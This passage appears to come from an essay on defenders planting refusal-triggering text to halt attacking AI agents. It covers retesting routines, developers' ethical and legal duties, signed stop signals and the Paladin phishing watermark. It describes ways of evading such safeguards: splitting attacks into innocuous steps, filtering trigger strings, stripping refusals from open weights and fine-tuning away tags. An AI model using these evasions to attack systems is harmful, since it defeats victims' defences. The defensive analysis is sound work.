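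Suppose a developer adopted it and an agent had just read a decoy containing a note that forbids security tests. The agent's next step is to read one more password, which is technically simple and which legitimate programs do routinely. The note changes the apparent purpose of the step but not its content, so the model would have less reason to stop. Even without planted text, though, the same model might refuse a request to copy every file that seems to contain a password and then delete the logs. The specialists judged such a request to be a meaningful part of an attack and rare in legitimate work.

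Such a policy would probably help most defenders, including some whose triggers it weakened. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can get around it by dividing an attack into steps that each look harmless, and they recommend adding controls that analyse many requests together. The framework covers only cybersecurity, so biological triggers would be unaffected unless developers applied similar reasoning there. If they did, a model might read a dangerous passage without refusing, because nobody had asked it to use the passage.

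### A maintenance routine

Whatever notice developers ought to give, a defender's practical answer is to repeat the initial tests and compare the results with good records. Besides the outcome of each run, the defender should record:

- the exact model, the host and the date
- the control program, including any fallback model
- whether the account had an exemption
- the trigger's wording, format and location.

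The defender should rerun the test after every release of a model it is worried about, and whenever a developer or host announces a change to its safeguards. It should also run a smaller test on a fixed schedule, because a host can adjust a filter without announcing it. Comparing saved copies of the developer's documentation is an easy extra check. For example, the test string in Anthropic's September 2025 guide was missing from the May 2026 version.

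A *control string* helps to explain a failure. This is a fixed text with a known effect, which the tester puts in a short prompt each time. Anthropic's string was nearly ideal for this. Without it, the defender can use the trigger text on its own:

| Trigger alone in a short prompt | Trigger during an attack | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the model | Stops the agent | The trigger still works |
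| Stops the model | Agent continues | The long history, the handling of tool output or a fallback model is defeating it |
| Model continues | Agent continues | The model or filter no longer reacts to the text |
| Model continues | Agent stops | Something else is stopping the agent, perhaps a refusal to hack |

The initial protocol's runs with a harmless paragraph in the decoy help to check the last possibility.

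The defender also needs to decide in advance what failure rate is too high. There seems to be no published standard, and one figure wouldn't suit everyone, because the right threshold depends on what the defender would do differently without the trigger.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a company expects one AI-run attack a year, which would cost $200,000 if nothing interrupted it. The agent reads the trigger in time in 90% of attacks. The company is thinking of postponing a change to its permissions that would cost $30,000 a year and halve the damage from an attack. The change would save

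0.5 × (1 − 0.9*s*) × $200,000

a year, which is more than $30,000 when *s* is below about 78%. The company can therefore justify the delay only if fewer than about 22% of agents carry on after reading the trigger. It sets its limit at 20%.

It decides to do 30 runs in which the agent reads the trigger, and to count the trigger as protection only if at most two of those agents continue. If the true failure rate were 20%, a result that good would occur less than 5% of the time. These are its (invented) results:

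| Test | July, Opus 4.8 | October, Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent continued after the trigger | 1 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Agent continued after a harmless paragraph | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Trigger alone stopped the model | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The trigger passes in July, but in October it fails 27% of the time, and the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 43%. If the trigger worked equally well on both models, a gap this large would occur by chance in only about one pair of tests in 40. The model still refuses the trigger text when given it alone, so the problem arises during the attack. In five of the eight failures, the transcripts show that the control program had switched to a fallback model. The company should now test that model separately.

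The company can act before it finishes that investigation. It stops counting the trigger as protection against Opus 5.5 and makes the permission change, which would save $34,000 a year even if the trigger still stopped 73% of the agents that read it. The trigger text can stay in the canary as long as it isn't disrupting the company's own agents.

Between releases, the company could do ten runs a month. If the failure rate rose from 3% to 27%, ten runs would reveal at least one failure about 96% of the time. If nothing had changed, they would still produce a failure about 29% of the time, so a single failure should lead to a full test rather than an immediate decision. Full tests of five models on two hosts would take 300 runs, about twice as many as Tracebit's whole July study.

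The example also assumes that every attacker uses the model the company tested. If only 60% of attacks came from models that refuse, the July result would give an average *s* of about 58%, below the 78% needed to justify the delay. The company should then have changed its permissions in July, even though the trigger had passed its test.

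## Deciding what developers owe to people who rely on refusals

A defender who retests a trigger every month to see whether it still works is trying to learn something the developer already knows. This suggests that developers owe defenders some help, which could mean keeping refusals working, warning people before changing them, or not overstating how well they work. Which of these duties applies depends partly on what has gone wrong.

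| What happened | Must the developer keep refusals working? | Must it warn people? | Must it avoid overstating them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It changed a filter on a closed model | No | Yes, with a public notice | Yes |
| Someone else stripped its open-weight model | No, because it can't | Only at release | Yes |
| It withdrew a signal that it had documented | No, unless it promised to keep it | Yes, and this is the clearest case | Yes |

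A duty not to overstate would be a small burden on honest developers. The other two duties could burden them more, so imposing those duties needs more justification.

### What we owe to people who expect something of us

In chapter 7 of *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that leading people to expect something can create duties towards them, even without a promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theories of the Common Law of Contracts* quotes three of his principles. Principle M forbids getting someone to do something by making them expect a return that one does not intend to give. Principle D requires due care not to create reasonable but false expectations when people would probably suffer significant loss by relying on them. Principle F covers deliberate assurances, including promises, and requires people to do what they assured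 others they would do.

Under Scanlon's Principle L, someone who has led another person to expect them to do something, on purpose or through carelessness, must take reasonable steps to prevent any significant loss that would result from not doing it. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) explains that only Principle F requires people to do what they led others to expect. The other principles let them warn or compensate instead.

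*A simple theory of promising* (Owens, 2006) gives an example of an expectation without a promise. A man predicts that he will probably join a demonstration, and a friend reserves a seat for him on a coach. The man doesn't have to go, but he should be sincere and have good grounds for the prediction, and if he changes his mind he should tell the friend in time to fill the seat.

A developer that publishes information about its safeguards is usually in a similar position. Principle F would apply only if the developer knew that the defender wanted an assurance and acted in order to provide it, and if each side knew that the other understood this. Anthropic has no such understanding with a company that has hidden a paragraph about pathogens in its password store, and probably doesn't know that the company has done so.

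Owens rejects Scanlon's explanation of why promises bind, but his own theory is no more helpful to the defender. He thinks a promise gives the person who receives it authority over the promiser's actions. Someone who has been promised a lift home can insist on it or release the driver. On this view, a duty to keep refusals working would give each defender a veto over changes to a developer's filter, and no developer seems to have granted one.

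### Applying this to the three cases

The duty to warn is strongest for the withdrawn test string. Anthropic had told customers in its guide that they could use the string, so they had good reason to build it into their software tests. Anthropic could have added a sentence to the guide saying that the string no longer worked, but it doesn't appear to have done so. By Scanlon's standard it should have, although most customers probably lost no more than a working test. The notice would also have reached the website owners who had started using the string to keep Claude out.

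The duty is weaker when a developer changes a filter. Anthropic has led people to expect that Claude will refuse to help with biological weapons, but not that it will abandon a hacking job because of a paragraph in a stolen file. Tracebit discovered that behaviour by experiment, so Principle L hardly applies. But Scanlon also argues, in chapter 5, that it is wrong to withhold information out of indifference when it would greatly help someone and sharing it would be almost no burden. That is enough to justify a short public notice of major changes.

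The developer of an open-weight model can't prevent other people from removing the model's refusals, and can't announce every copy that has had them removed. It can say at release that the refusals are removable. It should also make clear whether its safety results describe the weights or its own hosted service, because a defender could easily assume that a result obtained with the host's filter also holds for a downloaded copy. The start-up that sells a version of GLM-5.3 with the refusals removed advertises that fact, so it has led nobody to expect refusals. If it acts wrongly, it does so by helping people do harm.

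Tracebit, which sells the trigger, may have a clearer duty to warn than any developer. It told newsletter readers that a model's guardrails would become their defence, and it knows who its customers are. Principle L requires it to tell those customers if a string stops working on a major model. Tracebit has promised to publish new strings as it tests more models, which partly meets this duty, but customers can't tell from a new string that the old one has failed.

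### Three replies from developers

A developer could reply that it never promised anything. This reply rules out a duty under Principle F, but not the duties to take care and to warn, which don't depend on a promise. Owens points out that people can avoid promising by saying that they aren't promising, but can avoid responsibility for a prediction only by withdrawing or weakening it. So a general disclaimer in a contract wouldn't excuse a developer that advertised its safeguards as dependable. But if the developer stated prominently that refusals may change at any time and that outsiders shouldn't rely on them for security, readers would have no reasonable expectation for it to disappoint.

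Thomsen (2011), in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, describes this kind of qualification as a very slight burden. Any developer could publish one immediately. Defenders would then lose most of their moral claim to a warning, but they would at least know what to expect.

A developer could also say that it didn't know anyone was relying on its refusals. That was a good answer until July 2026, when Tracebit published its results. Large developers now have reason to know that some companies plant triggers, even if they don't know which companies. Owens considers someone who makes wild claims to a sceptical audience but should have realised that more trusting people would overhear. The speaker has wronged the people who believed the claims, even without meaning to address them. Defenders are like the people who overheard. A developer can't write to companies it has never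 heard of, so defenders can reasonably expect only a public notice.

Basing these duties on expectations would reward unreliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Scanlon's case of a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody believes the next one. A theory based on expectations has trouble explaining why the friend should keep it. Similarly, a developer that changed its filters every week without telling anyone would soon owe no warnings, because nobody would rely on the filters. This problem is a reason to support public notices on the simpler ground that they are useful and take little effort.

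The most persuasive reply is that freezing refusals would hurt legitimate users. Scanlon judges a principle by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject it, given the burdens it would impose and those that others would bear without it. Biology students and security staff could reasonably reject a rule that preserved mistaken refusals to keep hidden decoys working. Defenders can limit permissions and respond to alerts, but a student whose question the filter blocks may have no good alternative. This reply therefore rules out a duty to keep refusals working, but not a duty to warn defenders, because a developer can improve its filter and announce the change on the same day.

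### Whether developers should answer for guardrails

In CTC Sentinel (2026), Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, takes a stricter view of developers. He argues that guardrails are the part of a system that developers can most fairly be held accountable for. The knowledge that makes a model dangerous also makes it worth building, but a developer can test and improve guardrails from one release to the next. If a closed model still proves dangerous, its developer can restrict or withdraw it.

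Nobody can recall open weights after release, so Hadley wants developers to try to remove their own guardrails and publish the results beforehand. If removal succeeds and the model is very capable, he thinks the right response may be a controlled release or no release. He knew of no major open-weight release that had come with such a test.

This is a good argument for a duty to the public, but a much weaker one for a duty to a company that has planted a trigger. Hadley's pilot benchmark graded one answer to each question, with no tools and no follow-up, and refusals of direct questions are a poor predictor of how a model reacts to planted text during an attack. A developer could therefore do everything Hadley asks and still stop the trigger from working.

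He also wants to place duties on the companies between a developer and a user, such as repositories and hosts. Hosts could check on customers who run, at scale, models that have been stripped of their trained refusals. That might help defenders more than further demands on the original developer, because a host can still filter requests to such a model.

### Contracts and licences

A defender has no contract with the company that supplies the attacker's AI model, and that company's contracts with its own customers don't give the defender any rights either. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023, for example, stated that the agreement gave no rights to anyone outside it. Terms change, but a defender would be unwise to assume that a later version entitles outsiders to have the model refuse an attacker's requests.

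Licences for open weights offer even less protection to people who rely on refusals. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, and Alibaba has released many Qwen models under Apache 2.0. Both licences permit modification and supply the work "as is", without a warranty. Meta's use policy for Llama 3.2, by contrast, forbids people to remove safety measures, which gives Meta grounds to act against a company that openly sells a version without them. But a criminal group is unlikely to care, and the policy gives the group's victims no right to sue Meta.

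American courts sometimes enforce a promise made without an ordinary bargain. The Stanford notes describe an employer that promised a long-serving employee a pension whenever she chose to retire. When new managers later refused to pay it, a court enforced the promise. The employer had made her a clear promise and intended it to be binding, whereas a defender who copied Anthropic's test string from a guide could point only to advice for customers, which didn't say how long the string would work.

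### US liability for protecting other people

US law doesn't usually make people liable merely for failing to protect someone. An exception that might seem to help defenders is section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law. As the Kansas Court of Appeals quotes it in *Roe v Kansas Dept Of SRS*, the section covers someone who undertakes to provide services to another, paid or unpaid, and should recognise that a third person's protection depends on those services. If the provider fails to take reasonable care, the third person may be able to recover damages for physical harm.

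The claimant must also show either that the carelessness increased the risk of harm, that the defendant had taken over a duty the other party owed to the third person, or that the harm resulted from someone's reliance on the undertaking.

Section 324A fits claims such as *Johnson v. Aetna Casualty and Surety Company* (1972), a lawsuit against a liability insurer over a firefighter's death. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida found the section persuasive on what the insurer owed the firefighter. The section fits an attack by an AI agent much less well, because the developer's customer is the attacker. In *Gooch v. Bethel A.M.E. Church* (1990), the Kansas Supreme Court required that the defendant had taken positive steps to provide a service to someone else, and that this person had accepted it. An attacker who rents Claude accepts its help with programming, but it would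 be strange to say that the attacker has also accepted a filter as a service that protects the victim.

A developer could add that its safeguards are for the public, not any particular company. The Kansas court drew a similar distinction in *Roe*. A state department owed the public at large a duty to investigate reports of child abuse, but it could take on a duty to an individual through a positive act or an agreement. If Anthropic agreed to maintain a stop signal for a particular hospital, the hospital would have a better claim than a company that planted text without telling anyone.

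The limit to physical harm, meaning injury to people or damage to physical property, would exclude most claims anyway. A typical attack on a cloud account causes lost income, recovery costs and stolen data. The strongest case would probably involve a patient who was injured because ransomware shut down a hospital's equipment. The patient would still have to prove that the developer had undertaken to provide protection and that the trigger would otherwise have stopped the attack.

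There appears to be no published decision on whether a developer is liable to the victim of an attack because its model stopped refusing. These arguments are therefore predictions about how a court would extend older cases.

### US liability for statements about safeguards

A defender might instead complain that a developer's published safety results were wrong. One obstacle to that complaint is the New York Court of Appeals' decision in *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche* (1931). Touche's accounting firm had certified the accounts of a company that turned out to be insolvent, and Ultramares had lent the company money in reliance on them. EBSCO's *Ultramares Case Establishes Liability for Auditors* recounts that Chief Judge Cardozo refused to make the accountants liable to the lender for ordinary negligence. He feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate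 class".

Anyone can read a developer's safety report, so thousands of companies could claim to have relied on the same refusal rate. Cardozo had a very similar worry about accountants' liability. The law review article *Public Accountants and Attorneys* describes later inroads on his rule, but a developer would still have a strong argument against liability in New York.

The same court had been more generous in *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), also written by Cardozo. A seller hired a public weigher to weigh some beans, the weigher got the weight wrong, and the buyer paid too much. The court held the weigher liable to the buyer although they had no contract. A developer that sent test results to a list of registered defenders would be closer to the weigher than to the accountants, because a narrower group would be relying on it. The risk of liability gives developers an unfortunate reason not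 to help defenders directly unless the defenders first agree to limit it.

*Ultramares* didn't protect accountants from liability for fraud, so a developer that knowingly published false refusal rates would be in much more danger than one that made an honest mistake. An incorrect statement about the present, such as "our model refuses 99% of these requests", is also riskier than one about the future, such as "we expect to keep improving our safeguards". The Stanford notes quote a 2012 decision that rejected negligence claims based on promises or predictions. Such a statement could support a claim only if the speaker already intended not to carry it out, which would make it a deliberate falsehood. Of the duties a developer might owe, US law comes closest to enforcing the duty not to overstate.

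### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) explicitly treats software as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Models already on sale by then remain under a 1985 directive, and lawyers had long disagreed about whether that directive covered software.

A claimant under the new directive must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A contract can't exclude the liability. Only natural persons can claim compensation, however. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. If an agent destroys a defending company's customer database, the company therefore has no claim, though a customer who lost family photographs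 might.

That customer would have to show that the attacker's model was defective, meaning that it did not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court might accept that people are entitled to expect a leading model not to help with hacking. The customer would find it much harder to argue that people are entitled to expect the model to stop when it reads a planted paragraph about something else.

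The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exclusion would probably cover a hobbyist who publishes a small model. It is less clear whether it would cover a large company that gives away a model's weights while selling access to the same model, and some open-weight licences may be too restrictive to count as open source.

Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market also counts as a manufacturer. Removing a model's refusals could well be a substantial modification. If so, a start-up that sold such a model in the EU could be liable for it, though an injured person might find the original developer easier to locate. The rules start in December 2026, so no court has decided any of this yet.

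### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models and covers risks that include cyberattacks and biological weapons. Companies that sign it agree to use safeguards robust enough for the way they release a model, taking account of attacks such as hostile fine-tuning. The code's examples of safeguards include training a model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and delaying the release of its weights.

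This comes close to Hadley's demand that developers consider removal before release. But developers send their detailed reports to the EU's AI Office, and the code doesn't require them to tell outside companies when a filter changes. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but not Meta or any of the large Chinese developers, so the code gives defenders the least help with the most important open-weight models.

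### Notices of changes

Since the law offers defenders so little, they would gain more from voluntary arrangements. The easiest is for developers to publish a dated list of changes to their safeguards. A developer could report that it had changed how its biology filter treats tool output, without describing what the filter now lets through.

How much a notice is worth depends on how often the defender already runs tests. Take the earlier example of a company that expects one attack a year, with damage of $200,000, and whose trigger the agent reads in time in 90% of attacks. If a new filter cuts the trigger's success rate from 97% to 73%, the expected loss rises by

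0.9 × (0.97 − 0.73) × $200,000 = $43,200 a year

A company that tests monthly would discover the change after about two weeks on average, and would have taken on about $1,800 of extra risk by then. A company that tests yearly would take six months on average and take on about $21,600. Notices would therefore mainly help companies that rarely test, which are also the least likely to read them. Tracebit or another seller could solve that problem by reading the notices and alerting its customers.

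Attackers would also read the notices, and could learn from a detailed one when to return to a model that had been stopping their agents. But they can already test Tracebit's published strings in minutes, so they would learn little from a vague notice. Sending details only to vetted defenders would be safer at first, though they would probably leak if thousands of people received them. A developer should also be free to make an urgent repair before publishing the notice, for instance if someone is using a string to halt other people's agents.

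### A supported stop signal

A developer could go further and offer website and system owners a text that it commits to making its models obey. Anthropic's test string worked somewhat like this by accident, but it caused trouble because it could end anyone's session.

A narrower signal would avoid most of that trouble. A company could register its systems with the developer and receive a digitally signed text that lists them. A forged text would fail the signature check. A model that read a valid text would decline to act on the listed systems and tell its user why, but it would not end the session. If a malware author copied the text into a malicious package, a scanner could still analyse the package, because doing so would not require acting on the company's systems.

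The company's own agents would need a signed permission to keep working. This might also help a model tell an authorised tester from an attacker, because an attacker can easily write that a test is authorised but would have to steal a signed permission. An intruder who stole one could get past the signal, so permissions would need to expire quickly.

A standard signal's main weakness is that it would be easy to filter out, as the operator of the Wikipedia agent did with the test string. An attack framework could build in the same filter for all its users. The attacker's control program could also hide which system the agent was attacking. A supported signal would mostly stop careless attackers and people whose agents had reached a system by mistake, but it would not stop a model running on a private server with its refusals removed.

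The developer would have to pay for registration and signature checks, and its paying customers would get more interruptions. Defenders could pay a fee towards this, but small companies might then go without. A signal that worked on only one developer's models would also have limited value. Several large developers would need to agree on one format, as antivirus companies did with the EICAR file, and none has an obvious commercial reason to go first.

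### Shared test results

Defenders could share the testing without waiting for developers to agree on anything. In the earlier example, a full test of five models on two hosts takes 300 runs, so if 100 companies split the work, each would do three. Every company would still need to check that agents find the decoy in its own account, but they could all use the same estimate of how often the text stops a given model on a given host.

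Public institutes could do some of this work. According to Hadley, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot began offering the model. They found that its guardrails didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits. The assessment didn't involve planted triggers, but it shows that outside testers can report on a new model quickly enough to be useful.

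Developers could help most by giving testers access, such as the exemption that let Tracebit test Claude Opus. If they gave the same exemption to a few independent testers, and agreed not to withdraw it because of an unwelcome result, defenders would no longer depend on figures from a company that sells the triggers.

Published results would also tell attackers which models ignore triggers. This is a more serious problem than with change notices, because a good comparison would save each attacker from testing many models. The testers could publish results for a model only after enough companies had replaced the failing text, or publish a minimum success rate across all models without naming the worst. Either option would make the results less useful to honest readers. Someone might also submit false results to make a failing trigger look dependable, so the group would have to repeat a sample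 of its members' tests.

### Signals that survive modification

None of these arrangements would help much once an attacker has a private copy of a model. A developer might try to build a signal into the weights that survives modification. Pang, Meng and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Paladin* for phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful links.

Before releasing a model, the developer trains it to add a hidden tag whenever it writes a phishing email. In the simplest version, the tag is an invisible character after "Dear" or "Subject", and an email provider can find it almost instantly with a text search. In a subtler version, the model makes slightly different word choices. To detect these, the provider has to compare how likely the text is under the tagged model and under the original one. Both versions are meant to let other people recognise the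 phishing emails, and neither makes the model refuse to write them.

Pang and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. With the simplest training method, they detected nearly all phishing emails when the request contained the words "phishing email". When the request was for the same kind of message but didn't contain those words, detection fell to between 0.4% and 14%.

With another training method, the detector caught far more of the emails that Llama 3 wrote in response to disguised requests (82% to 99%). This isn't much of a success, because in the main test the Llama 3 models trained this way also led the detector to misclassify more than 80% of harmless emails, and a detector that flags nearly everything will catch most phishing. With Qwen 2.5 models trained the same way, the detector caught only 35% to 43% of these emails.

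The researchers then fine-tuned the tagged models on 250 untagged phishing emails, as a criminal might. For the version with an explicit phrase and an invisible character, detection accuracy dropped by more than 30%. The subtler tags survived better, but checking for them took several hundred times as long, and Pang and colleagues don't consider them practical on a large scale. They acknowledge that attackers who know about the tags could easily remove them with further fine-tuning.

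Secrecy is therefore essential to Paladin, but it is hard to maintain in wide use because every email provider that looks for the tag has to know what it is, and an attacker needs only one leak. After that, attackers could defeat the simple version by deleting invisible characters from each message. They could also add the tag to a competitor's ordinary emails so that providers block those emails. The developer would have to pay for the extra training, and providers would have to pay for the checks and deal with false alarms.

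Adapting Paladin to agents that carry out attacks would be harder still. An email is long enough to hide a pattern in, but a request to a cloud service is short and has a strict format, so an extra character might make it fail. A developer could perhaps train a model to choose a recognisable name whenever it creates a new user or key, though nobody appears to have tested this. A defender who saw that name would know that the model was probably responsible, even if someone had removed its refusals. This wouldn't work if the attacker had told the agent which names to use.
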